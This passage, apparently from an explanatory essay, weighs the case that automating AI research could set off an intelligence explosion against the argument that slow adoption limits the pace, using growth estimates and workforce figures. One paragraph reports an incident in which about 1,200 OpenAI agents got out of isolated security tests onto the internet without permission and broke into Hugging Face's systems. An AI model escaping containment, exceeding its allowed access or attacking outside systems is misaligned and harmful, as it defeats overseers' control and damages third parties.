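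In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, published in September 2026, 22 researchers conclude that preliminary evidence suggests an intelligence explosion is possible, and that governments should prepare for one (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Clark had gone further in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), writing that he believed AI research would be automated end to end, and that this would lead into a future almost impossible to forecast. The paper is worth taking seriously because some of the researchers can see unreleased systems. But they chose to write it together, so it does not show what AI researchers in general think. Davidson and Eth are also among them, so it is not an independent check on Forethought's estimates.

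In one worked forecast, Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three fields of AI research, which puts λ, the effect of adding researchers, at 1.40 and β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, at 1.01. Each doubling of software efficiency then takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress reaches ten times today's pace after about a year and a half of full automation.

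A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the speed of progress by 2.6. That is hard to believe, since researchers duplicate one another's work. Davidson and Houlden use 0.6. With that value and the same r of about 1.4, each doubling would take 89 per cent as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up would take about three years. In two of the three fields, the 90 per cent range for r includes values below 1, at which progress would slow down. Unlike Davidson and Houlden, Chan and colleagues include no initial jump in speed when AI takes over the research, and adding one would bring the tenfold speed-up sooner.

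They do expect the automated workforce to be enormous. OpenAI alone could generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and they estimate that an AI needs about 500,000 tokens to do a day's research. That would be equivalent to 20 million researchers, with a range from 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that an AI as good as a top researcher would cost no more to run than today's systems.

Chan and colleagues also say that some tentative extrapolations of METR's time horizons have AI completing months-long research projects by mid-2028. The result depends heavily on the chosen trend. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, a time horizon that doubles every four months would reach about nine months of full-time work by mid-2028, but only about five weeks at the older rate of one doubling every seven months.

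### Whether adoption sets the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to change the world over decades even if research moves quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products that companies build with them, and people's adoption of those products. Adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and production lines around electric motors. Caution and regulation slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

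They argue that product development has speed limits too. Makers of self-driving cars had to learn from real roads, and could add cars only as fast as safety allowed. If most valuable skills require this kind of experience, a company cannot acquire them by running more copies of an AI in a data centre.

People who expect a takeoff inside AI companies reply that the loop does not need outside customers. Chan and colleagues point out that AI research is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success. A company can also use an improved system in its own research almost immediately. The factory comparison is weaker here because the company that develops the system is also its first user and has no production line to rebuild. Much of the automation could happen before anyone outside the company knew about it.

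This reply is good on AI capabilities but weaker on their effects on the world. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects AI researchers to compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. Chan and colleagues concede that even AI far better than people at most things might not speed up technological progress much, because experiments, supply chains and regulatory approval take time. AI could therefore take off inside a few companies while economic growth stayed close to normal for years, and Christiano's test would not detect it.

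Some effects of AI do not depend on people adopting it. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking security tests in isolation got onto the internet without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had not chosen to use those agents. Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits apply much less to attacks than to uses that people have to accept.

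Their argument about experience matters more for the feedback loop itself. OpenAI's agents need frequent help with longer research tasks, and models have done badly at designing tests that researchers find useful. If AI can learn this judgement only from the slow results of real projects, the limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe would apply inside the laboratories too. But if it can learn it from fast experiments that a computer can score, the takeoff could be well under way before most companies had adopted the previous generation of AI.
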